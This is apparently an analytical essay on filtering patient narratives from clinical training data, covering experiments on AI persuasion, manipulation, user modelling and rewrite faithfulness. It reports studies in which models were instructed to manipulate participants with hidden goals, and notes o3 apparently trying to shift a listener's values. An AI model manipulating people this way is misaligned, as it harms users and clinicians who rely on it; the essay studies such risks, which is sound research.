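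Randomly recruited people moved opinions by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI systems still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, moving opinions by about 13.

The second experiment suggests why. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write messages of about 51 words at roughly human speed. Its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.6 points. The limits reduced the AI's total effect by about 30%. They applied to length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers had also told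 the AI to persuade by providing information, which may explain why the quantity of information mattered.

If persuasion depends heavily on supplying facts quickly, removing patient stories may not reduce it much. A model trained on painkiller guidelines still has plenty of facts it can use to talk someone into a treatment. Filtering could also appear to make a model less persuasive just by shortening its answers. Experimenters should therefore test each model twice, once with no length limit and once with all models writing the same number of words.

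### Persuasion that changes what people do

People may report a new opinion without acting on it. In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked for real donations to Save the Children, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind measured how Gemini 3 Pro affected the beliefs and actions of 10,101 people, in nine studies covering three topics in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same goal but no instruction to manipulate, and a control group read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could give up or stake part of their payment.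 In the health studies, for example, they could exchange some of it for a trial of a food supplement. The supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know that until the end.

The table compares people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate with people who read cards. Each number is an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. In finance, 316 of the 644 people who talked to the model (49%) strengthened their existing view, compared with 99 of the 588 who read cards (17%). The odds are 0.96 and 0.20, and their ratio is 4.76. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

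| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| Switched sides | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |

In health, the model led more people to switch their preferred supplement but had no clear effect on what they did. A medical experiment that measured only stated preferences could overestimate a model's influence. These results don't show that people resist persuasion about health, because the cards in the health studies looked like reviews from other users and were unusually effective, with 58% of readers strengthening their view. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be due to its safety training. A filtering experiment can avoid much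 of this difficulty by comparing filtered and unfiltered models directly on the same health decision.

The study also casts doubt on scoring persuasion by counting tactics. When instructed to manipulate, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its messages about public policy, compared with 8.8% without the instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, but the model may have used more fear on people who were already resisting. Still, a filter that removed every appeal to guilt from a model's messages could leave it just as persuasive.

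### Why small filtered models are hard to test on people

A pretrained model continues text rather than holding a conversation, so the experimenter has to fine-tune it on dialogues before testing it on people. Those dialogues contain the kind of text about people that the filter removed. Even after fine-tuning, a small model may contradict itself or lose track of the conversation, and participants will then stop taking it seriously. If filtering makes the model's writing slightly clumsier, its persuasion score will fall whether or not it knows less about people.

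The other obstacle is the number of conversations needed. Hackenburg and colleagues collected about 1,000 conversations with the elite debaters, and the margin of error on the comparison with AI was still 1.5 points either way. If a small unfiltered model moved opinions by 4 points and filtering cut this to 3, the model would lose a quarter of its effect, but the drop would be too small to detect with that margin. Halving the margin takes about four times as many conversations, and a trade-off curve needs that many at every removal level. There is also an ethical problem, because a model with gaps in its medical knowledge may confidently tell participants false things about their health.

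A cheaper option, proposed here, is to use arguments whose effect on people is already known. The experimenter shows the model a description of a reader and two arguments, then checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the one that persuaded such readers more. This works for models that can't converse, and random guessing would score 50% on average. But a model could do well by recognising persuasive arguments without being able to write them.

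Simulated listeners are also cheap, but their results can be too high or too low. Akbulut and colleagues also ran their policy conversations with simulated users. With instructions to manipulate, 64.5% of messages contained manipulative tactics, about twice the share with real people, although the instructions in the simulations could be more adversarial. Simulated listeners can also be much harder to persuade than people, as in an experiment where the listener was a strictly logical computer program.

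### User modelling: reading the person in the conversation

The most direct test of user modelling is to show a model some messages and ask it about the writer. "My eGFR is down to 28, should I hold the ibuprofen?" probably comes from someone with medical training or long experience of kidney disease. "My ankles are puffy and Mum says it's the pills" suggests someone younger. The tests here are proposals and the numbers are illustrative, except where a study is named.

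If 70% of the writers in a test are women, a model that always answers "woman" scores 70%. An experimenter can avoid this by averaging the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men, so that a constant answer scores 50%. The test should also separate traits that writers state from traits they only imply. Answering "nurse" after reading "I'm a nurse" only takes reading comprehension, which no filter should be expected to change.

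Some inferences about users also depend on medical knowledge. Someone who takes donepezil, a dementia drug, is probably old, and a model can infer this from facts about the drug without training on any patient's story. A filter for narrative will leave many such clues in place, so user modelling can't fall to zero in a model that is still good at medicine. The traits that matter most for manipulation, such as loneliness or fear of disappointing the doctor, are less closely tied to medical facts and should have a separate score.

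A model may also register a trait without mentioning it. To check this, researchers can train a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. If *h* is the list of activations after the model has read a message, a simple probe estimates

$$p(\text{writer is anxious}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

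where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on messages whose writers' state is known. The experimenter then tests the probe on new writers.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and that information may come from wording alone. Anxious people use different words from calm people, and the activations encode the words. A sensible baseline is therefore a classifier that sees only word counts. Suppose this classifier scores 74%, a probe on the unfiltered model 86% and a probe on the filtered model 80%. The filtered model retains 83% (30/36) of the ability measured against a coin flip, but 50% (6/12) measured against word counts. The second figure is closer to the effect of filtering on the model because it excludes the accuracy that word counts alone can provide.

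Probes also can't show whether the model uses the information. To find out, an experimenter can shift the activations in the direction of *w* while the model writes a reply and check whether the reply becomes more reassuring. If it doesn't, the probe may have found information that doesn't affect the reply.

Measuring how well a model adapts to someone over a long conversation requires a different test. In one possible design, two users ask the same question about a new blood pressure tablet. Earlier in their conversations, one mentioned that she works nights, and the other showed that he doesn't understand the word "dose". A rater sees both replies and matches each to its user. A model that doesn't adapt its replies will score about 50%, the same as guessing. Before rating, the experimenter should remove phrases such as "since you work nights", which give the answer away. The test also needs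 a control for memory, because a model that is good at modelling people may still fail to adapt if it can't retrieve details from early in the conversation.

None of these tests checks whether a model finds out what it doesn't know about a user. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes a game that does. A persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals, each with effects on three things the listener may like or dislike. There are nine facts in all. To win, the persuader must reveal two particular facts and must avoid revealing two others, and which facts these are depends on what the listener knows and wants. If the persuader reveals *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

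$$P = \frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}.$$

Of the $9^n$ equally likely sequences of facts, $7^n$ avoid both harmful ones. The formula subtracts the $6^n$ that also miss the first necessary fact and the $6^n$ that miss the second, then adds back the $5^n$ that miss both, because it subtracted those twice. The probability is highest with six facts, at 7.5%.

In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. When the persuader could see the listener's information and preferences, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, won 65% of games and people won 22%. When these were hidden, o3 won 6% and people won 29%. The model used information about the listener well but was poor at obtaining it. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts.

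This distinction matters in medicine. A doctor who gets a patient to mention her ibuprofen has asked what the other person knows and waited for the answer before deciding what to say, which o3 failed to do. If filtering weakens this skill, the model moves to the right on the trade-off plot but also gets worse at taking a history. If filtering weakens only the use of stated information, the model may keep its ability to take a history.

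### One axis or three

Two further experiments with the persuasion game suggest that it would be a mistake to average the scores for theory of mind, persuasion and user modelling and plot a single curve. In both, people replaced the program as listeners. They played a role with assigned preferences in one experiment and used their own preferences in the other. The table shows how often the persuader won.

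| Listener | Persuader | Listener's mind hidden | Listener's mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

With hidden information, o3 almost never persuaded the program but persuaded about half of the human listeners. It hardly asked them anything (0.4 questions per game with assigned preferences). The researchers also worked out what the program would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3's messages persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Most of o3's success with people must therefore have come from something other than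 a well-planned choice of facts.

It is less clear why o3 was better at persuading people than the program. Human listeners often volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask, which it did badly. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck to its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader out of politeness. In at least one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change what the listener cared about. The paper also says that o3 may have failed against the program because it planned poorly or because the program was an unfamiliar kind of conversation partner, in which case the failure is weaker evidence about its theory of mind.

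The numbers behind the table are also small. Only one AI model took part, and o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see the listener's mental states. The 94% is 17 of 18 games. The researchers also discarded 224 of the 422 games with real preferences because the listener's first choice didn't match the preferences they had inferred from a survey. I would not put much weight on any single percentage, but the contrast between 6% and 51% is hard to explain by chance.

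Other evidence also suggests that a model can persuade people without knowing much about them. Hackenburg and colleagues trace AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. Akbulut and colleagues point out that studies of tailoring messages to the individual have had mixed results. One found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a larger experiment on political opinions found only small effects. If the small effects are typical, a model could lose much of its ability to model users and still persuade almost as well.

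An average would hide this. In the invented example below, two filters reduce human-modelling capacity by the same 25% on average.

| Reduction in | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 50% | 25% |
| Persuasion | 5% | 25% |
| User modelling | 20% | 25% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

With a single axis, both filters would have the same horizontal position, and a developer would choose whichever preserved more clinical ability. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to check a model's treatment plans has good reason to worry about persuasion. Filter A would leave the model nearly as able to talk those doctors into a bad plan, even though it would be much worse at stories like the one about David and his wine.

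The experimenter should therefore draw three curves with the same clinical loss on the vertical axis. They may look very different. If persuasion comes mostly from fluent writing and a large supply of facts, the persuasion curve could be almost vertical, because clinical ability would fall at each removal level while the model stayed about as persuasive as at the start.

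## Rewrite quality: when the rewriting causes the effect

A point on the trade-off curve means little unless the amount of narrative is the only important difference between the filtered and unfiltered training data. This is hard to guarantee when a language model rewrites the text. The rewriting model may drop clinical facts along with the narrative, or invent new ones. Either error will usually lower clinical scores, which makes removing narrative look more harmful to clinical ability than it is. But the rewriting model may also turn untidy notes into clear prose that is easier to learn from, which raises clinical scores and can hide real harm from removing the narrative.

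Developers could avoid the problems caused by rewriting if they only deleted text, but Mrs K.'s terror of getting dizzy on the stairs is in the same sentence as the fact that she halved the dose. Deleting the whole sentence loses the dose change, and deleting only the fear leaves a fragment. A rewrite can keep "she halved the dose" and drop the rest.

Deletion and rewriting can also push the measured ability in opposite directions. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. These requests succeeded 38.8% of the time for a model trained on all the pages and 43.8% for one trained only on pages that scored 0. When they added rewritten versions of the mildly harmful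 pages, the rate fell to 33.6%. Their explanation is that a model that never sees harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewrites also included explanations of why the material was harmful, so they taught something that the original pages had not.

### Rewriting a patient's account before answering

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy provide the most detailed measurements of what gets lost when a model rewrites patients' stories. They tested 12 models on MedQA cases retold in patients' voices. A Gemini model wrote the retellings, an automated check confirmed that each contained every original fact, and three doctors who read 300 of them found nothing missing or altered. The models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical voice, 54.6% on the financial voice of someone short of money, and 53.1% on the cultural voice, which is full of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. The 9.6-point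 drop for a patient's voice means 26% more wrong answers.

In one case, a shopkeeper has a form of dementia that changes behaviour and language. In the cultural voice, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Even so, eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations. Eight of the 11 diagnosed him correctly when the case used the clinical voice.

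In one version, the models first rewrote each account as a clinical vignette, which halved the gap. They were told to keep every symptom, number, exposure and remedy, and to drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. This is close to the third-person clinical prose on the removal ladder. In a second version, the models filled in a fixed schema instead. The table gives average accuracy for the 11 models that could follow these instructions.

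| What the model answered from | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account itself | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Clinical prose | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |
| Fixed schema | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |

The schema narrowed the gap about as much as the prose did, but only by making the answers worse for every voice. Overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower with the schema than with prose, and it was lower in all 11 models. Part of this drop is due to the particular schema, which had no field for exposures and came with instructions to leave out home remedies.

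A language model also compared a sample of the write-ups with the accounts, fact by fact. The last row of the next table comes from a simpler automatic check of all the prose rewrites.

| | Clinical voice | Financial voice | Cultural voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts kept in prose | 96% | 84% | 81% |
| Facts kept in the schema | 80% | 73% | 72% |
| Prose rewrites with an invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose | 8% | 29% | 19% |

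Thirty-four percent of the prose rewrites of patient voices gave a numerical age that was not in the account, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, so the models had probably memorised some of the cases.

These errors affected the answers. In the sample, the patient-voice penalty after rewriting was 2.0 points, and it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how many facts each rewrite had kept. Accuracy rose by about 2 points for every 10 percentage points of facts kept and fell by about 1 point for each clinically relevant invention. The penalty after rewriting was therefore mostly due to missing facts. Researchers running a filtering experiment could easily mistake the effect of facts the rewriting model left out for the effect of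 losing the narrative.

Singh's team does not attribute the original penalty to voice alone, partly because the retellings differed in temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The temperature was 0.25 for the clinical voice and 0.90 for the patient voices. The clinical versions were also in the third person and the patient versions in the first. The team did not produce a neutral paraphrase at the higher temperature, which would have helped separate these influences. Doctors did not check the fact counts.

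### From answering to training

In this study, models rewrote text when they answered a question, and their weights never changed. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how training on such rewrites would affect a model. A model can only guess when a write-up omits the fact a question depends on, but a fact dropped from one training document usually still appears in other reports or in a textbook. I expect each lost fact to reduce accuracy much less in training.

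Systematic errors are an exception. If the rewriting model removes home remedies from every report, the filtered model may never learn which of them interact with prescribed drugs. If it adds "no known drug allergies" to thousands of reports, the filtered model may learn to answer as if patients have none.

The rates of lost and invented facts are more likely to carry over, because they describe the rewriting model and its instructions. The prose rewrites lost many more facts from the patient voices, which contained far more narrative. In a training corpus, the reports with the most narrative would probably lose the most clinical facts. Lost facts would then increase with the removal level, and even in a larger experiment, the plot would not distinguish the effect of losing facts from the effect of removing narrative.

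### Counting lost and invented facts

Two numbers describe how faithful a rewrite is:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{original facts that the rewrite keeps}}{\text{all facts in the original}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{facts in the rewrite that the original supports}}{\text{all facts in the rewrite}}.$$

Ten facts from the kidney case illustrate how to score a rewrite. The patient is 58 and a woman, her ankles are swollen, her kidneys are failing, and she has no infection and no blockage. She took ibuprofen, several times a day, for months, and she told her doctors on the fourth day. A hypothetical rewrite reads: "A 58-year-old woman with no known drug allergies had ankle swelling and kidney failure. Tests excluded infection. She had taken ibuprofen 400 mg." It keeps six of the ten facts, so its recall is 60%. It contains eight claims, but two of them, the allergy statement and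 the dose, are invented, so its precision is 75%.

Neither number measures how much a fact matters. The rewrite left out "several times a day" and "for months", which are the main reasons to suspect the ibuprofen. An audit should therefore report drugs, doses, timing and denied symptoms separately from minor details.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) applied these measures to a sample from 4.6 million rewritten hospital notes. The rewriting models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were told to produce high-quality text, with no instruction to remove narrative. Precision was high, but recall was poor for notes of more than 2,000 words. Llama 3.1 kept only 31% of the facts in these notes when it rewrote each note whole. When it rewrote them in pieces of about 150 words, recall rose to 79%, but precision fell from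 90% to 87%. Models that saw only part of a note sometimes added plausible details that the rest of the note did not support. Mistral's recall for long notes was 72% when it rewrote them whole and 78% in pieces. The fact check was exploratory and used another language model as judge.

Broad clinical tests can miss such losses, and an experimenter who relied on them alone would wrongly conclude that the rewriting had preserved the clinical content. Liu and colleagues trained prediction models on the original notes and on the rewritten ones, and both groups of models predicted deaths in hospital and readmissions about equally well. But the models trained on notes rewritten whole scored 4% to 10% lower at assigning the right diagnosis codes from a list of about 8,000.

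Concepts that a medical dictionary classes as "Mental Process" were among the five types that the rewriting models most often left out. The category is rough, but this finding suggests that a model may remove some mental content without being told to. An unfiltered arm passed through a rewriting model may therefore contain less narrative than the experimenter thinks. The audit should count statements about beliefs, motives and feelings as well as clinical facts.

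A check of rewrite quality should also separate the rewriting model's mistakes from the losses that the filter requires. If the experimenter's rule removes patients' motives, the rewrite must omit Mrs K.'s fear of dizziness, even though a doctor could use it to choose a better tablet. Any resulting loss of clinical ability is a real effect of removing narrative. If the model also drops her blood carbamazepine level, that is an error, and any loss it causes should be excluded from the trade-off curve.

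### When rewriting makes better training text

Some developers rewrite web pages only to get better training data, and their results show how much rewriting alone can change a model's scores. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts of ordinary and rewritten web text. A model trained only on the ordinary pages averaged 11.8 on 12 general tests. With the same pages and the same rewriting model, the average ranged from 11.8 when the instructions were to produce textbook-style passages to 15.3 when they were to produce mathematical word problems. When the researchers averaged over four sets of instructions and varied the rewriting model, scores ranged from 14.5 to 16.6. Repeated training runs differed by less than half a point.

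Compared with a strong collection of ordinary web pages, text rewritten as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, from 9.3 to 7.7. A fixed clinical schema is also a kind of table, so its format alone could raise scores on medical questions and lower scores on stories about people, which would make the filter look good on both measures. Niklaus and colleagues also warn that some gains may come from training text that looks like the tests. Clinical rewrites in question-and-answer form would have the same advantage on a medical exam.

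Rewriting can also improve training data by adding facts that the rewriting model learned in its own training. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) compared models trained on ordinary web pages with models trained only on rewritten ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, models trained on ordinary pages averaged 0.190, those trained on pages from the paper's own small rewriting model averaged 0.202, and those trained on pages from an earlier method that used a much larger model averaged 0.187. Whether rewriting helped on average therefore depended on the method, although the earlier method had started from a different sample of pages. The earlier method still did better than ordinary pages on tests of world knowledge, and Yu and Xiong suggest that the large model had added facts of its own.

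In the kidney case, a rewriting model might add that ibuprofen blocks prostaglandin production, which the original report never mentioned. The statement is true and would help the filtered model on an exam, but an audit should still count it as an addition because the filtered model would be learning medicine from the rewriting model rather than from the filtered reports.

Rewriting can be faithful to the original and still produce good training text. Yu and Xiong trained their rewriting model with rewards for preserving the meaning, structure and length of each page, and the rewrites kept 95% of the original key points. When they removed those rewards, the average score of models trained on a mixture of ordinary and rewritten pages fell from 0.217 to 0.195.

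Clinical text can benefit from rewriting too. *Rephrasing Electronic Health Records for Pretraining Clinical Language Models* (2024) reports that adding rewritten notes to real ones improved a model's predictions of clinical text, by an amount that varied with the rewriting model and the instructions. When Liu and colleagues added rewritten notes to the originals, the score on 391 rare diagnosis codes rose from 0.036 to 0.104 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewrites that lose clinical details can therefore still improve a clinical model when the originals remain in the training data.

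The share of the data that is rewritten also matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text. If an experimenter rewrites a third of the reports at a middle removal level and all of them at the highest, clinical ability could rise and then fall even if narrative had no effect on it.

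A bigger rewriting model or better source text would not remove the problem. Kang and colleagues found that rewrites by a 70-billion-parameter model were no better for training than those by an 8-billion-parameter one. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports an average score of 49.2% when the rewritten pages came from high-quality sources and 48.6% when they came from low-quality ones. Edited case reports and patients' forum posts may therefore benefit from rewriting to different degrees. General averages can also hide losses. When Maini and colleagues added rewritten pages, the average on nine general tests rose from 42.7% to 43.5%, but the score on trivia questions fell from 34.6% to 33.0%.

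### How a 15% loss of facts passes for a cost of removing narrative

In a hypothetical experiment, a model trained on original case reports scores 60% on a medical exam where guessing gives 20%. Removing narrative has no effect on clinical ability, but the rewriting model accidentally drops 15% of the clinical facts. In the worst case, those facts appear nowhere else in the training data and the score above chance falls in proportion. The filtered model then loses 15% of the 40 points above chance, or 6 points, and scores 54%. Its retained fraction is 34/40, or 0.85. The experimenter would attribute the 15% loss in clinical ability to removing narrative, although the dropped facts caused all of it.

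If two thirds of the dropped facts also appear in textbooks, only 5% of the facts are missing from the training data and the loss shrinks to 2 points. Even a 2-point loss could be larger than the effect the experimenter is looking for.

The main control is a narrative-preserving rewrite, in which the same model rewrites the same reports into similar prose but is told to keep what people believe, want and feel. The next example, also invented, shows why this control needs a fact audit. In it, removing narrative itself lowers the score by 3 points, clearer prose raises it by 8, and each 1% of facts lost lowers it by 0.4.

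| Training text | Lost facts | Clearer prose | Lost narrative | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Rewritten, narrative kept | −4 (10% lost) | +8 | 0 | 64% |
| Rewritten, narrative removed | −6 (15% lost) | +8 | −3 | 59% |

The filtered model seems to have lost only 1 point compared with the model trained on the original reports, but it lost 5 points compared with the model trained on the narrative-preserving rewrite. The 5-point gap overstates the effect of removing narratives because the filtered rewrite also lost 5% more facts. Those facts account for 2 points, so removing the narratives accounts for the other 3.

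In a real experiment, nobody would know how much losing a fact reduces clinical ability. The experimenter could instead delete from the narrative-preserving version the clinical facts that only the filtered version lost by mistake, and delete from the filtered version any facts that only it gained. The two versions would then contain nearly the same medical content, so no correction would be needed.

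### Keeping the rewriting the same in every arm

The first proposed control is to use the same rewriting model at every removal level, including the one that removes nothing. The model should rewrite all the reports in each arm, so that the share of rewritten text stays constant. The temperature and narrative person should also stay constant, since Singh's team could not rule out either as a cause of the penalty it found. Third-person prose can contain as much narrative as first-person prose. For example, "She feared that her daughter would find another sitter" still describes Mrs K.'s motive.

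Matching length is harder. The prose rewrites in that study cut patient accounts from 261 words to 174 and from 301 to 167, and a rewrite that kept the narrative would normally be longer. Asking for a longer filtered version is risky because a model with few facts left may pad the text with invented ones. It is safer to shorten the narrative-preserving version and then check that it still includes the beliefs and motives in the original.

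The experiment should also include arms that only delete text. One model trains on the original reports with their narrative statements removed, and another on the same reports with an equal amount of non-narrative text removed instead. Deletion leaves awkward gaps, but it can't introduce an invented dose or the rewriting model's knowledge. If clinical ability falls by a similar amount with deletion and with rewriting, each relative to its own control, the loss of narrative is a plausible cause. If it falls only with rewriting, the rewriting model is the more likely cause.

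Finally, the experimenter should repeat at least a few removal levels with a rewriting model from a different family. In Singh's study, the share of patient-voice rewrites with invented details ranged from 5% for one model to 39% for another. A model that follows instructions closely may also produce worse training text. Niklaus and colleagues found that a Qwen model followed the required format in all of 1,000 rewrites, against 68% for a SmolLM2 model, yet the SmolLM2 text trained better models. They attribute this to repetition, since 115 of the Qwen rewrites opened with the same words. A filtered model could also learn from such repeated patterns.

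Using two rewriting models doubles the number of training runs at those levels, but the audit requires no training. Rewriting a few hundred reports with and without their narrative is enough for a first estimate of the difference in facts kept. If that difference is as large as the 12 to 15 point gap between clinical and patient voices in Singh's study, the experimenter should fix the instructions or change the rewriting model before starting any training runs.

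## Residual cues: what filtering leaves behind

Even an accurate rewrite can leave residual cues in the training data. A residual cue is information about people's minds or traits that remains after filtering or rewriting. For example, a hospital record stripped of every quotation, motive and emotion may still end with "left against medical advice". A reader can infer that the doctors wanted the patient to stay and that the patient disagreed. If a model learns about people from such cues, its human-modelling capacity will fall less than one would expect from the removal level.

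Residual cues have four main sources. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| A passage the classifier missed | "She hid the empty ibuprofen packet before her brother arrived." |
| A clinical fact that implies something about a mind | "Left against medical advice." |
| Word choice that reveals the patient or the clinician's attitude | "Patient claims to have taken every tablet," where another doctor would write "reports". |
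| A pattern from the rewriting model | It writes "took less than prescribed" if the original gave a motive, and "missed doses" if the patient forgot. |

### Passages that the classifier misses

Rathi and Radford measured how much classification errors affect filtering meant to remove medical knowledge. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped some of its labels at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels. Flipping 5% of the labels would raise the error rate to about 15%. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors made little difference once it was high.

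Real filtering errors are systematic, which could make them worse than random ones. A classifier for patient narratives would probably catch "she feared" but miss the hidden ibuprofen packet, because that sentence contains no word for a mental state. Stories that imply mental states without naming them would then stay in the training data. They may also be more instructive, since the reader has to work out what the woman wants her brother to believe.

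A developer can catch more passages by lowering the classifier's threshold. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough, presumably because a large model can learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text. But more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else.

The harm from filtering depends on the filter's precision (the share of flagged passages that belong to the target) and its recall (the share of target passages that it flags). Shilov and colleagues report that an earlier biology classifier, from O'Brien and colleagues, had a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%. In a collection with 10,000 narrative passages, a filter with those rates would delete 9,800 of them, along with about 12,500 other passages. In clinical text, many of those other passages would probably record doctors' reasoning, which a medical model needs.

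A filter that misses only a few passages can lose much of its effect. Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. The loss on Spanish text was high when the filter caught every Spanish story but dropped quickly when even a few got through. The data contained roughly 720 million tokens of Spanish, so a filter that misses 1% still leaves about 7 million tokens.

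Their gradient masking method confines target knowledge to a part of the network that the developer later sets to zero. It was much less affected by missed text. In one run, 20% of the Spanish had no label, so the model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish as if they were ordinary text. Its final loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This is probably because the reserved part learns Spanish from the labelled stories first, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly updates that part too.

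This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Filtering, however, may become less effective as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning (deliberately planting harmful training text), which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A larger model trained on more data would then need a more accurate filter.

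Gradient masking may be much less able to confine theory of mind to one part of a network than it is to confine Spanish. Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, whereas a sentence about a false belief uses the same words as a sentence about a true one.

### Why the last few percent matter most

A simple assumed law shows why a small miss rate can have a large effect. Let *r* be the fraction of narrative content that remains in the training data, and suppose that a model's loss on text about people is

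$$\text{loss} = L_0 \, r^{-0.1},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss with no filtering. The table shows how many times higher the loss becomes, first with a perfect classifier and then with one that misses 10% of the passages it should remove.

| Intended removal | Loss with no misses | Loss with 10% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.07 × | 1.06 × |
| 90% | 1.26 × | 1.18 × |
| 99% | 1.58 × | 1.25 × |

With a perfect classifier, the loss rises slowly until little narrative is left. Removing the first half raises it by only 7%, while going from 90% to 99% removed raises it by more than removing the first 90% did. An experimenter who stopped at 75% would see a rise of 15% and might conclude that models hardly learn about people from narrative.

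If a classifier misses 10% of the narratives, the misses barely reduce the effect of filtering at 50% intended removal, but they eliminate more than half of it at 99%. Filtering with this classifier can't raise the loss above 1.26 times its original value, however high the intended removal level.

Under such a law, each tenfold reduction in the remaining narrative multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the amounts tested should be spaced logarithmically. Training models on 100%, 30%, 10%, 3% and 1% of the narrative would be more informative than using evenly spaced amounts.

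The same calculation applies to text outside the medical records. Suppose patient stories make up a fifth of the corpus text that teaches a model about people. Deleting all of them leaves 80% of that text and raises the loss by about 2%.

The exponent of −0.1 is an assumption, and the law can't hold down to zero, where it predicts an infinite loss. Theory of mind could also appear abruptly once a model has enough examples, in which case the loss on text about people would be a poor guide to it. An experimenter should therefore fit the curve to measured scores rather than assume its shape.

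### What clinical facts and word choice reveal

Some clues survive filtering because they are part of the medical information. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that machine learning models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A sensible narrative filter would leave vital signs such as blood pressure in the data.

Written notes contain many more clues. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied nursing notes on almost 58,000 self-identified Black or white patients at two hospitals, one in Boston and one in New York. They deleted explicit mentions of race and trained classifiers to infer it from the remaining text. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where guessing gives 0.5. After they also removed the 25 words most predictive of each race from the Boston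 notes, the AUC was still 0.73. Forty-two doctors who read ten of the redacted notes got 54% right, and they described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses.

Some of the predictive words named diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, which is more common in Black patients. Others reflected what the nurses chose to write. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. Nurses wrote "very difficult" slightly more often about Black patients. In one test, a model changed its guess of the patient's race from Black to white after the researchers added "loving and caring" to a note's description of a visiting mother. Readers learn about the nurse's attitude from such words, even if the note records nothing the patient thought.

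A filter could look for attitudes directly. *Negative Patient Descriptors* describes a classifier that sorts descriptions of patients into negative, positive and irrelevant, and scored 0.935 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. But standardising the vocabulary may not be enough. *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* reports that clinicians' use of a fixed set of sleep-related keywords predicted children's race or ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72. A schema with fixed fields could have the same weakness if doctors fill in different fields for different patients.

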